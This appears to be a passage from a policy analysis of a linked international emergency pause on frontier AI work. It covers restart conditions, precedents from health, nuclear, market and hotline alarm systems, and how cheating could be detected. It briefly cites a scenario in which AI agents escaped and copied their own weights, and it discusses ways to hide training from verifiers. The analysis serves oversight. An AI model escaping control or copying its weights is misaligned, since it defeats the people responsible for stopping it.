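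Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse centralised data centres, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument may support a long halt, but it is weaker for an emergency pause, because the usual alternative to a linked pause is national regulation, which does not concentrate power in the same way.

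Their safeguards include narrow powers, shared control and transparency. The head of the technical body would serve four years, with a possible second term, and the council could remove them at any time. However, the council's members would also fund the organisation, and other countries could join its discussions only by invitation. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favours a system centred on the United Nations, with wider representation. More voting members would make the organisation harder to capture, but would also make it harder to reach a decision within 30 hours.

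The weak international body in the five-country example avoids much of this problem because it has no keys or chip licences. A corrupt director could send false alerts but could not switch anything off. However, members can also disobey the body. If they later wanted technical controls, they could require several countries to use their keys together. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest this for releasing locked models, and it could also prevent one official from stopping everyone's chips.

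### When may work restart?

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for restarting should be higher than the one for pausing. A model that failed one set of tests might have to pass a harder and more varied set. Otherwise its developer could adjust it to pass the original tests without removing the danger. They also expect other developers to want to restart sooner than the one whose model caused the alarm.

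The most careful work on ending restrictions is Finke's, although it concerns a limit on training compute that would last for years. Finke judges possible conditions by four qualities, in order of importance:

1. accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it
2. respect for each country's control over its own affairs
3. verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell when the condition has been met
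4. successful use in earlier treaties

The first and third of these often conflict because it is easy to check whether a date has passed but hard to check whether AI has become safer. The table gives Finke's ratings, and its last column applies them to an emergency pause.

| Condition for easing limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Use in an emergency pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Good for the first few days, because everyone knows when the pause ends |
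| No AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Poor, because a quiet week proves little while the work is stopped |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Good if narrowed to a specific repair |
| Countries have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | None, because it would take years |

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could end the agreement or extend it by two years. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. In a linked system, the notice period would also prevent a government from escaping a pause of days or weeks by announcing that it was leaving.

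There is little precedent for good exit conditions. Finke examined major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and none lists achievements that would end the whole treaty. Their terms on ending mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

MIRI's conditions for lifting its proposed halt are far too demanding for an emergency pause. They may include a record, built over years, of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an expert consensus that the solutions work. If a linked system adopted those conditions, its first alarm could stop work for decades.

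An emergency pause can avoid the problem by setting different conditions for different developers. In the five-country example, a developer that only used the faulty software could restart once it had repaired the flaw, an outside team had tried and failed to break out again, and the developer's monitors had caught a staged escape. Its national regulator would check the results, and another member would have a day to object. This could reasonably take less than a week.

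The developer whose agents copied the weights would also have to account for every copy and credibly explain why the agents behaved as they did. METR's estimate suggests that a full explanation might take weeks or months, but this would delay only the model in question. If a copy were still missing, members would have to decide whether keeping everyone else's training paused would help to find it, which it often would not.

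Outside tests are useful but can give false confidence. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected system to produce harmful answers. None got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A restart based on a two-day test should therefore begin with limited work and close monitoring. The regulator should also be able to stop that developer again without another international vote.

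The end date also changes who has to provide evidence. During the first four days, a developer that wants to restart early must show that its work is safe. After that, countries that want to extend the pause must persuade a majority that the work is not safe. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to expire may spend the time preparing to speed up afterwards. This hardly matters in a four-day pause, but if members keep extending it, they may need to restrict those preparations as well.

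## How well have international alarm systems in other fields worked?

Nobody has tried a linked AI pause, so the closest evidence comes from alarm systems in other fields. Governments have warned one another about disease outbreaks for generations and about nuclear accidents since 1986. Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too far, and rival powers keep hotlines open for crises. Of these systems, only the stock exchanges' can halt the activity itself, and their rules apply within one country.

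### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 197 countries. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak exposed the weakness of the older version.

Each country has a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The country must be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it. If the event might be an international emergency, the country then has 24 hours to notify WHO. Officials decide by asking four questions, which *Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?* lists:

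- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a country must notify the WHO of an event if it answers yes to at least two of the assessment questions. Countries must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. The article describes these four as automatic international emergencies, but the IHR make only the notification automatic.

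WHO's Director-General decides whether to raise the formal alarm by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern". An Emergency Committee of experts advises the Director-General, and the country where the danger began can present its case to the committee. If that country and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the process continues, so the country has no veto.

The declaration does not itself stop anything, because the Director-General can only issue temporary recommendations, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines as "non-binding advice". These lapse after three months unless renewed. Countries may go further than WHO recommends, for example by closing a border, but they must then explain why to WHO within 48 hours, and WHO can ask them to reconsider.

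#### From first report to alarm

| Outbreak | WHO first learns of it | Declaration | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 days |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |

WHO made its 2009 declaration quickly, but according to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, critics accused it of spreading unnecessary fear, and several countries ignored its recommendations. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* links this episode to WHO's hesitation over Ebola five years later, when the outbreak met the legal conditions for a declaration in March but WHO waited until August to make one. If that is right, a false pause of AI work would lose days of training and also make officials slower to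 act on the next alarm.

*Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) gives a different explanation, based on internal WHO documents and interviews. By 2014, specialists had come to see Ebola more as a neglected tropical disease than as a global threat, so they ranked it low on their lists of dangers. The two explanations are compatible. Lists of AI dangers could similarly lead officials to dismiss a familiar kind of failure just as it becomes more serious.

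*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* also faults the criteria for giving too little weight to whether a country needed outside help to control the outbreak. West Africa's health services were soon overwhelmed. The equivalent for AI is whether a developer can confirm that it can stop its own system.

WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak from a notice on a Wuhan government website. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, although the IHR require one within 24 hours. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and supported a declaration a week later. Time had also been lost before WHO heard of the outbreak, and Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) write in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* that local reporting delays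 set back the global response by several weeks.

After WHO declared an emergency, there was further delay as many governments waited to see what would happen. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis for WHO's members, called February 2020 a "lost month" for this reason. An earlier declaration would have done little in the countries that waited.

#### Why governments keep quiet

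Reporting an outbreak is expensive. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS, and cites an estimate that the outbreak cost the world economy $40 billion. China's government had feared such losses and was slow to disclose the outbreak.

Under a long-standing bargain in international health rules, countries report outbreaks early, and in return other countries keep restrictions on travel and trade to a minimum. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to the first international conference on cholera in 1851. Governments often impose heavier restrictions than the bargain allows, so a minister who expects borders to close anyway has good reason to delay reporting and wait for another test result.

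The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from a 2014 paper by Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries before and after two changes. In 1988, after an outbreak at the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began to require pilgrims to be vaccinated and gave special attention to those from countries with meningitis, so reporting cases could make travel harder for a country's own people. In 1996, an international scheme began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks.

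The share of countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule, relative to the earlier trend, and rose by about 6 under the vaccine scheme. Neither change applied to measles, and measles reports showed no significant shift. The fall under the Saudi rule was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks had been smaller and a government could more plausibly claim to have none.

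This is an observational study, and its result for the Saudi rule is the weaker of the two. When measles is the comparison, the fall shrinks to 3.4 points and is only marginally significant. The vaccine scheme also came with a standard reporting method, which may account for some of the rise, but the rise was larger outside the belt, where the new method should have mattered least.

A developer with an unreleased model is in much the same position as a country outside the belt, since few outsiders could contradict it if it reported nothing. Such developers will probably file few reports if a linked system responds only with a pause and bad publicity. The system would need to offer something like the vaccine, such as engineers to help contain the problem, early access to other companies' fixes, or protection from fines. A promise that competitors with the same flaw will also have to pause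 might be a stronger incentive than any of these.

WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial information. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that this gives governments less reason to hide an outbreak. For AI, similar information could come from cloud companies, employees and victims of incidents, such as Hugging Face.

Some failures to report have more ordinary causes. Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, and half rated a lack of staff as a high-impact barrier. Economic and reputational worries also held back reports. The sample is small and mostly from poorer countries, but a national AI office with nobody on call at night would have the same staffing problem.

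#### What the recent amendments changed

WHO's members adopted many amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the main changes. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm. Countries "should" consult WHO about events that are still too unclear to assess, and WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows if a country refuses its help and the risk is large enough. Both provisions previously used "may". WHO must also work to remove barriers to vaccines and other health products during an emergency, which moves the system slightly closer to rewarding countries that report.

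The members rejected an "early action alert" for events below the level of an emergency, so health officials still lack the formal middle step that many AI proposals include. The amendments also create a committee to oversee the IHR, but it can only advise and assist.

Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR). Several of them are only waiting for their parliaments to approve, but for now different countries have different rules. This happens because IHR amendments bind every country that does not object by a deadline. That process brings in most of the world quickly, but it also lets a major power opt out by sending a letter.

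The part of the IHR that transfers best to AI is probably the list of diseases that countries must always report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls it the clearest precedent for an alarm that can be raised before harm occurs. But the IHR also depend on large outbreaks becoming visible, as they eventually fill hospitals and turn up in travellers abroad. An AI system's escape inside one company may leave no sign that anyone else could see.

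### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government at first told other countries nothing. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The country that had the accident must then "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. The first message gives the time, exact place and nature of the accident. The country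 then adds what it knows about the cause, the size and content of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken. Every member keeps a contact point open around the clock.

The convention covers military reactors as well as civilian ones, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. It sets no reporting deadline in hours. It does not cover near misses that release no radioactive material and are unlikely to do so.

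It also gives nobody the power to stop a reactor. After the Chernobyl disaster, the plant's three surviving reactors returned to service, and the last one ran until December 2000. Ukraine closed it under an agreement with the G7 countries and the European Union that included money for replacement energy. Lithuania later shut two reactors of the same general design as a condition of joining the EU. In both cases, other countries got the reactors closed by offering something valuable in return, and it took many years.

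The convention does not guarantee that a country will report. In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur in nature, but no country reported a release. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) combined measurements from many countries and traced the source to the southern Urals, with the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia as the likely origin. Russia denied it. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger people there, so Russia could argue that the convention did not apply even if the release was its own.

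An AI incident report could copy the convention's short first message, because a time, a place and the type of event are enough for others to start looking. But the convention also benefits from other countries' ability to detect fallout that crosses their borders, whether or not the responsible government cooperates. AI incident reporting would lack this check when model weights are stolen, because they emit nothing that a neighbouring country could measure.

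### Stock exchanges

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% in one day. US exchanges then adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all listed shares when a main index falls by a set amount. The current rules measure the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
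| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The exchanges' own computers stop matching buyers with sellers, so no official has to judge whether a fall in prices is a real emergency, and no company can keep trading because it disagrees. Everyone also knows when a 15-minute halt will end, so nobody has to negotiate a restart.

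The 7% rule stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The index still closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, but it never reached the 13% level. A working group of the exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. But the exchanges were assessing their own rules, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

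An earlier version of the rules failed to halt trading on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% during the day, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. The lowest trigger at the time was a 10% fall. Regulators later approved the present, lower thresholds.

China made the opposite mistake with its stock market circuit breaker. From the start of January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, and a few minutes after trading resumed the loss reached 7%. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening.

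China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, while the American gap is six. If the American market had used China's limits in March 2020 and prices had moved the same way, it would have closed for the day on all four dates.

#### Does a threshold speed up the fall?

China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect". Investors who expect a halt sell early to avoid being locked in, and their selling brings the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model how this can happen. Prices become more volatile as they near the threshold, so a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

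Evidence from real markets is mixed, and much of it concerns price limits on single shares. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction and then resumed normal trading, so investors had little reason to rush to trade. The comparison is rough because the markets differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a brief halt with a known end causes less of a rush than a long closure.

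AI developers might rush in a similar way. A developer that expected a pause once a model reached a certain test score could hurry to finish the training run, copy the weights to a site the pause didn't cover, or put off the test. A four-day pause would give it much less reason to do any of these than an open-ended one.

Stock market circuit breakers are the best evidence that an automatic stop can bind fierce competitors at once, but they would be hard to reproduce for AI. Everyone in the market sees the same index at the same moment, and AI has no comparable measure of danger. Exchanges also control the systems that trading runs through, while frontier training takes place in many companies' data centres. A cloud company could automate something narrower, such as cutting off a training cluster when a large file of weights starts to leave it. But a rule in one country would not bind companies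 elsewhere, just as American circuit breakers do not stop anyone trading in London.

### Crisis hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and were less likely to be mistranslated.

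The hotline's first serious test was the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. The United States used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack. A hotline is meant to let one side explain a sudden military movement before the other has to guess at it, though historians cannot show that this message prevented a clash.

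The hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. War on the Rocks dates the presidential one to April 1998 and the agreement on a military one to February 2008. Kurt Campbell, then a senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that when Americans had called, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room. American analysts often say this happens because Chinese officers need political approval before they can speak, and because Beijing thinks a reliable hotline would encourage the US military to take more risks near China.

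In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in response. China's published list of countermeasures included cancelling talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks, and meetings on safety at sea, but did not mention the hotline. Whether or not it was suspended, the hotline was of little use in practice. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

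The two governments agreed to restore contacts in November 2023, but UA.News reports that they made only limited use of the channel afterwards. A new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the maritime safety meetings, which began under a 1998 agreement. They argue that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it is regular, narrow and of practical use to both. The meetings continued for many years, but their regular schedule did not protect them in a serious political dispute. Beijing cancelled them, along with other talks, in August 2022, and they resumed in 2024.

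Like a military hotline, the AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 helps only if someone answers. Both governments could give their engineers standing permission to acknowledge a technical alert without asking a minister. The engineers could also send test messages every day, so that they would notice a silence before an emergency. Neither measure would help if a government chose to show anger by refusing to talk.

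### Which systems can stop anything?

In all three international systems, national governments keep the power to act. The exchanges can enforce a halt because they run the trading systems that have to stop.

| System | Does it notify others? | Who can order a stop? | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Yes, within 24 hours of assessing an event | Nobody internationally; WHO recommends and governments decide | None; WHO can share information and ask a country to reconsider |
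| Early Notification Convention | Yes, "forthwith", if a release may affect another country | Nobody internationally; each country controls its own reactors | No penalties; countries can opt out of binding dispute settlement |
| US market-wide circuit breakers | Yes, every trader learns of a halt at once | The exchanges, automatically under rules approved by the regulator | Strong; the exchanges stop processing trades, and regulators can punish violations |
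| US–Soviet and US–China hotlines | Only if one side calls and the other answers | Nobody | None |

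## Could a participant keep going in secret?

A stock exchange runs the systems it halts, but a government that joins an international pause cannot see into its rivals' data centres, so it needs a way to verify that they have stopped. A participant could cheat by disguising forbidden work as permitted work at a known site, or by using a hidden one. Disguised work is the bigger worry in a pause of a few days, because a small hidden site can't do much in that time, but hidden sites matter more as the months pass.

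Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight published proposals and found more attention to preventing cheating on monitored chips than to finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

### What a verifier could learn in days

The timings below are rough. The middle column assumes that participants set up the lists, meters and rights of entry before the alarm.

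| Method | Within days | Over months |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Whether the chips at a declared site match an existing list | Where chips sold in earlier years have gone |
| Power and heat | Whether a whole metered site has gone quiet | Which unexplained buildings are data centres |
| Network traffic | Whether a site is exchanging more data than it should | Whether several sites are sharing one training run |
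| Records of what chips computed | Whether a sample of declared work is genuine | Whether declared work accounts for everything the chips did |
| Inspectors | Whether the machines in a particular building are off | Whether a country's list of sites is complete |
| Whistleblowers and spies | A warning, if somebody happens to give one | A much better chance that somebody talks |

Chips draw far more electricity when training a model than when idle, so a power meter can show within hours whether a whole data centre has stopped. But a narrow pause, like the halt to some reinforcement learning in the five-country example, leaves the rest of the data centre running. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and scoring its answers, so from outside it can look a lot like serving customers. This makes narrow orders, which developers would tolerate best, the hardest to check. In a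 serious emergency, participants might have to switch off whole clusters because a full shutdown is something they can prove. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off as the fallback whenever monitoring leaves doubt.

If a site keeps working, the verifier has to find out what its chips are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, propose six layers of checks:

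- security features inside the chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a participant would have to defeat all of them to cheat. But they designed the layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and a four-day pause gives a verifier much less evidence.

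The sensor layer shows how such a check might work. A developer declares a training run and saves copies of the model along the way. The verifier picks a few stretches of the run at random, repeats the computation on machines that both sides trust, and checks that it turns one saved copy into the next. The verifier then uses the chips' power use to estimate how much work they could have done, and compares that with the total declared. A higher estimate suggests undeclared work. With 100,000 chips, even a 5% error in the estimate could hide the work of 5,000 chips.

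Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and Barnett and colleagues rate both it and espionage high for readiness. In an emergency, however, whistleblowers may come forward too late. Suppose a secret project employs 500 people, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 92% over a year (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), but under 3% over four days. If the state frightens its staff enough to cut each person's yearly chance to 0.05%, the 92% drops to 22%.

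Governments have long experience with inspectors and informants from arms control, but the technical methods are much less proven. Baker and colleagues write that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these methods, and that until research advances, a determined state could probably get around the chip and sensor layers.

### What could a hidden cluster do?

The time a hidden cluster needs for a training run is:

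days = F ÷ (N × s × u × 86,400)

F is the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, s each chip's top speed in operations per second, and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second at 40% use, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them about 29 days.

| Hidden chips | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
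|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |

During a four-day pause, the 10,000-chip cluster would complete about 1.4% of a 10²⁶ run, which is hardly worth the risk of exposure. During a one-year pause, it could finish the run with 11 weeks to spare.

This reassurance about short pauses applies only to large new training runs. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which 10,000 hidden chips could exceed in seven hours. An emergency pause will often concern an existing model, and a participant who had copied the weights to a hidden site beforehand could keep improving or running it throughout. The commercial gain from a few extra days would probably be small, but the danger that prompted the pause would continue.

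### How small must a site be to hide?

Satellites can identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

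The 10 MW cut-off rests mainly on one test of a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny number, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records would help narrow the search, but a constant 10 MW load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill.

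Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to power such a site without the public grid.

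A participant might even put its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could probably run 100,000 H100-equivalents there and perhaps conceal them completely once they were working. Satellites would be more likely to detect construction or maintenance, if somebody was monitoring shipyards and cable-laying vessels. The site would be so expensive that it would make sense only to an operator that cared more about secrecy than cost, and there would be easier ways to cheat on land.

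#### Following the chips

Sales records can also help investigators look for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though most of those chips probably belong to ordinary small owners.

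A government may know who owns AI chips without knowing which building they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres had located 15% of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. The first figure is a share of chips and the second a share of capacity, but even the higher figure leaves more than half of the capacity without a known address. A government could locate more with customs files and the power to question owners.

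Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* relays a much more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips. If they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days.

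Smuggled chips no longer appear in the normal records. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and investigative reporting account for less than half of the median estimate of chips smuggled to China. Searching for the rest would take months, so a chip register can help in an emergency pause only if it exists before the alarm is raised.

#### Splitting the work

A cheating participant might avoid building a large site. Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before they exchange results, so a developer can spread a run over distant sites with slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. A developer could rent a modest cluster from each of several cloud companies, and none of them would see anything above the threshold.

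*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that the clusters' data volumes and internet addresses might reveal the scheme, but cloud companies would have to share that information with one another. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes other possible responses, including limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster and lowering the maximum size it can reach without monitoring. Lowering the maximum size would mean monitoring many more harmless users.

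MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates a developer that uses only such clusters, joined by consumer internet connections thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. To match the 10,000 chips in the example above, the developer would need 625 sites, plus more to make up for the slow connections. It would have to equip and maintain them all without one leading investigators to the rest. Nobody could arrange this in response to a four-day pause, but a state might manage it during a long one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing. That seems too strong while frontier training still depends on a few kinds of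 specialised chip, but the objection becomes more convincing as training spreads out.

### A compute limit loses its effect

Finke points out that a fixed limit on training compute doesn't pause AI development, because better methods and data keep improving the models trained below the limit. To keep the same effect, the limit has to fall as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that compute falls by a factor of k each year, a limit that starts at L₀ must be L₀ ÷ kᵗ after t years.

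The value of k is very uncertain. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range for the halving time, five to 14 months, corresponds to yearly falls of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The present rate could lie outside that range, since the data end in 2023 and don't include most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

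| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after two years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 289 days |
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days |

More efficient chips make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart put the annual improvement in computing per watt at about 1.6 times. If a cheat could obtain the newer chips, a hidden building with the same electricity supply would do about 2.6 times as much computing after two years, and the 32 days in the threefold case would fall to about 13.

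Members could revise the limit often. Scholefield and colleagues note Heim and Koessler's suggestion to do so "every couple of months". Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less compute than before. But each cut brings more companies and smaller sites under the rules, and the verifier is much less likely to find a hidden site with fewer than about 10,000 chips.

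Over four days the decay is only about 1% even at the threefold rate, so an emergency pause can ignore it.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Advocates of a long pause sometimes borrow the idea of breakout time from nuclear arms control. For Iran it meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI it would be the time a cheater needs to gain a decisive lead after it starts to break the rules. An agreement can survive cheating if

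B > D + R

where B is the breakout time, D the time it takes to detect the cheating and R the time it takes to respond effectively.

Suppose a 10²⁶ run would give a decisive lead, and a cheat has 10,000 hidden chips. B is 289 days. If verifiers need 180 days to find the site and governments need another 60 to shut it down, they stop the run with 49 days to spare. Two years later, with the threefold annual decay, B is 32 days and the same response would come about seven months too late. Members would have to lower the limits, find cheats faster or reduce the number of chips that could be hidden.

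The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers followed the same logic. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and limited its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. The American government estimated that this lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The deal was meant to give other countries enough time to notice cheating and act, and it didn't require anyone to prove that Iran would never cheat.

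The comparison works best for new chips. Enrichment and chipmaking both depend on specialised equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three companies make the high-speed memory. Controlling production at so few firms is feasible and probably easier than controlling centrifuge parts. The deal also shows that a government may accept intrusive inspections by countries it distrusts. Before the United States withdrew in 2018, international inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The agreement broke down for political reasons, which verification could not have prevented.

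The comparison with Iran's centrifuges works badly for chips that already exist. There are more than 20 million frontier AI chips, about a thousand times the number of centrifuges Iran had. Iran could put most of its centrifuges into storage with little harm to its economy, but AI chips also serve hospitals, banks and scientists, so a government can't justify removing them as easily. Many chips had also reached unknown owners before anyone tried to keep count.

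A bomb also needs a fairly fixed amount of uranium, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, and nobody knows how much compute would give a decisive lead. AI may speed up its own development if a cheating participant can use each model to help build the next. Uranium enrichment can leave particles that inspectors find months later by wiping surfaces with a cloth, but a computation leaves nothing outside the machines once the operator has deleted the records.

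Even the Iran deal's inspection rules would be too slow for an emergency pause. A dispute over access to a suspicious undeclared site could last up to 24 days. That is acceptable when a country needs a year to make enough material for a bomb, but a four-day pause could end before the inspectors got in.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector who can see what a chip is computing may also see a model's weights, the methods behind it or a military project. Weights are small enough to steal and worth billions of dollars, so a developer has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, but a developer secretly breaking a pause would give the same reason.

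The simplest compromise limits what inspectors look at. They could count chips, read power meters and seal machines that are switched off, without seeing any data. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a country cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during some inspections. This approach needs little new technology and suits a complete shutdown, but inspectors couldn't use it to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

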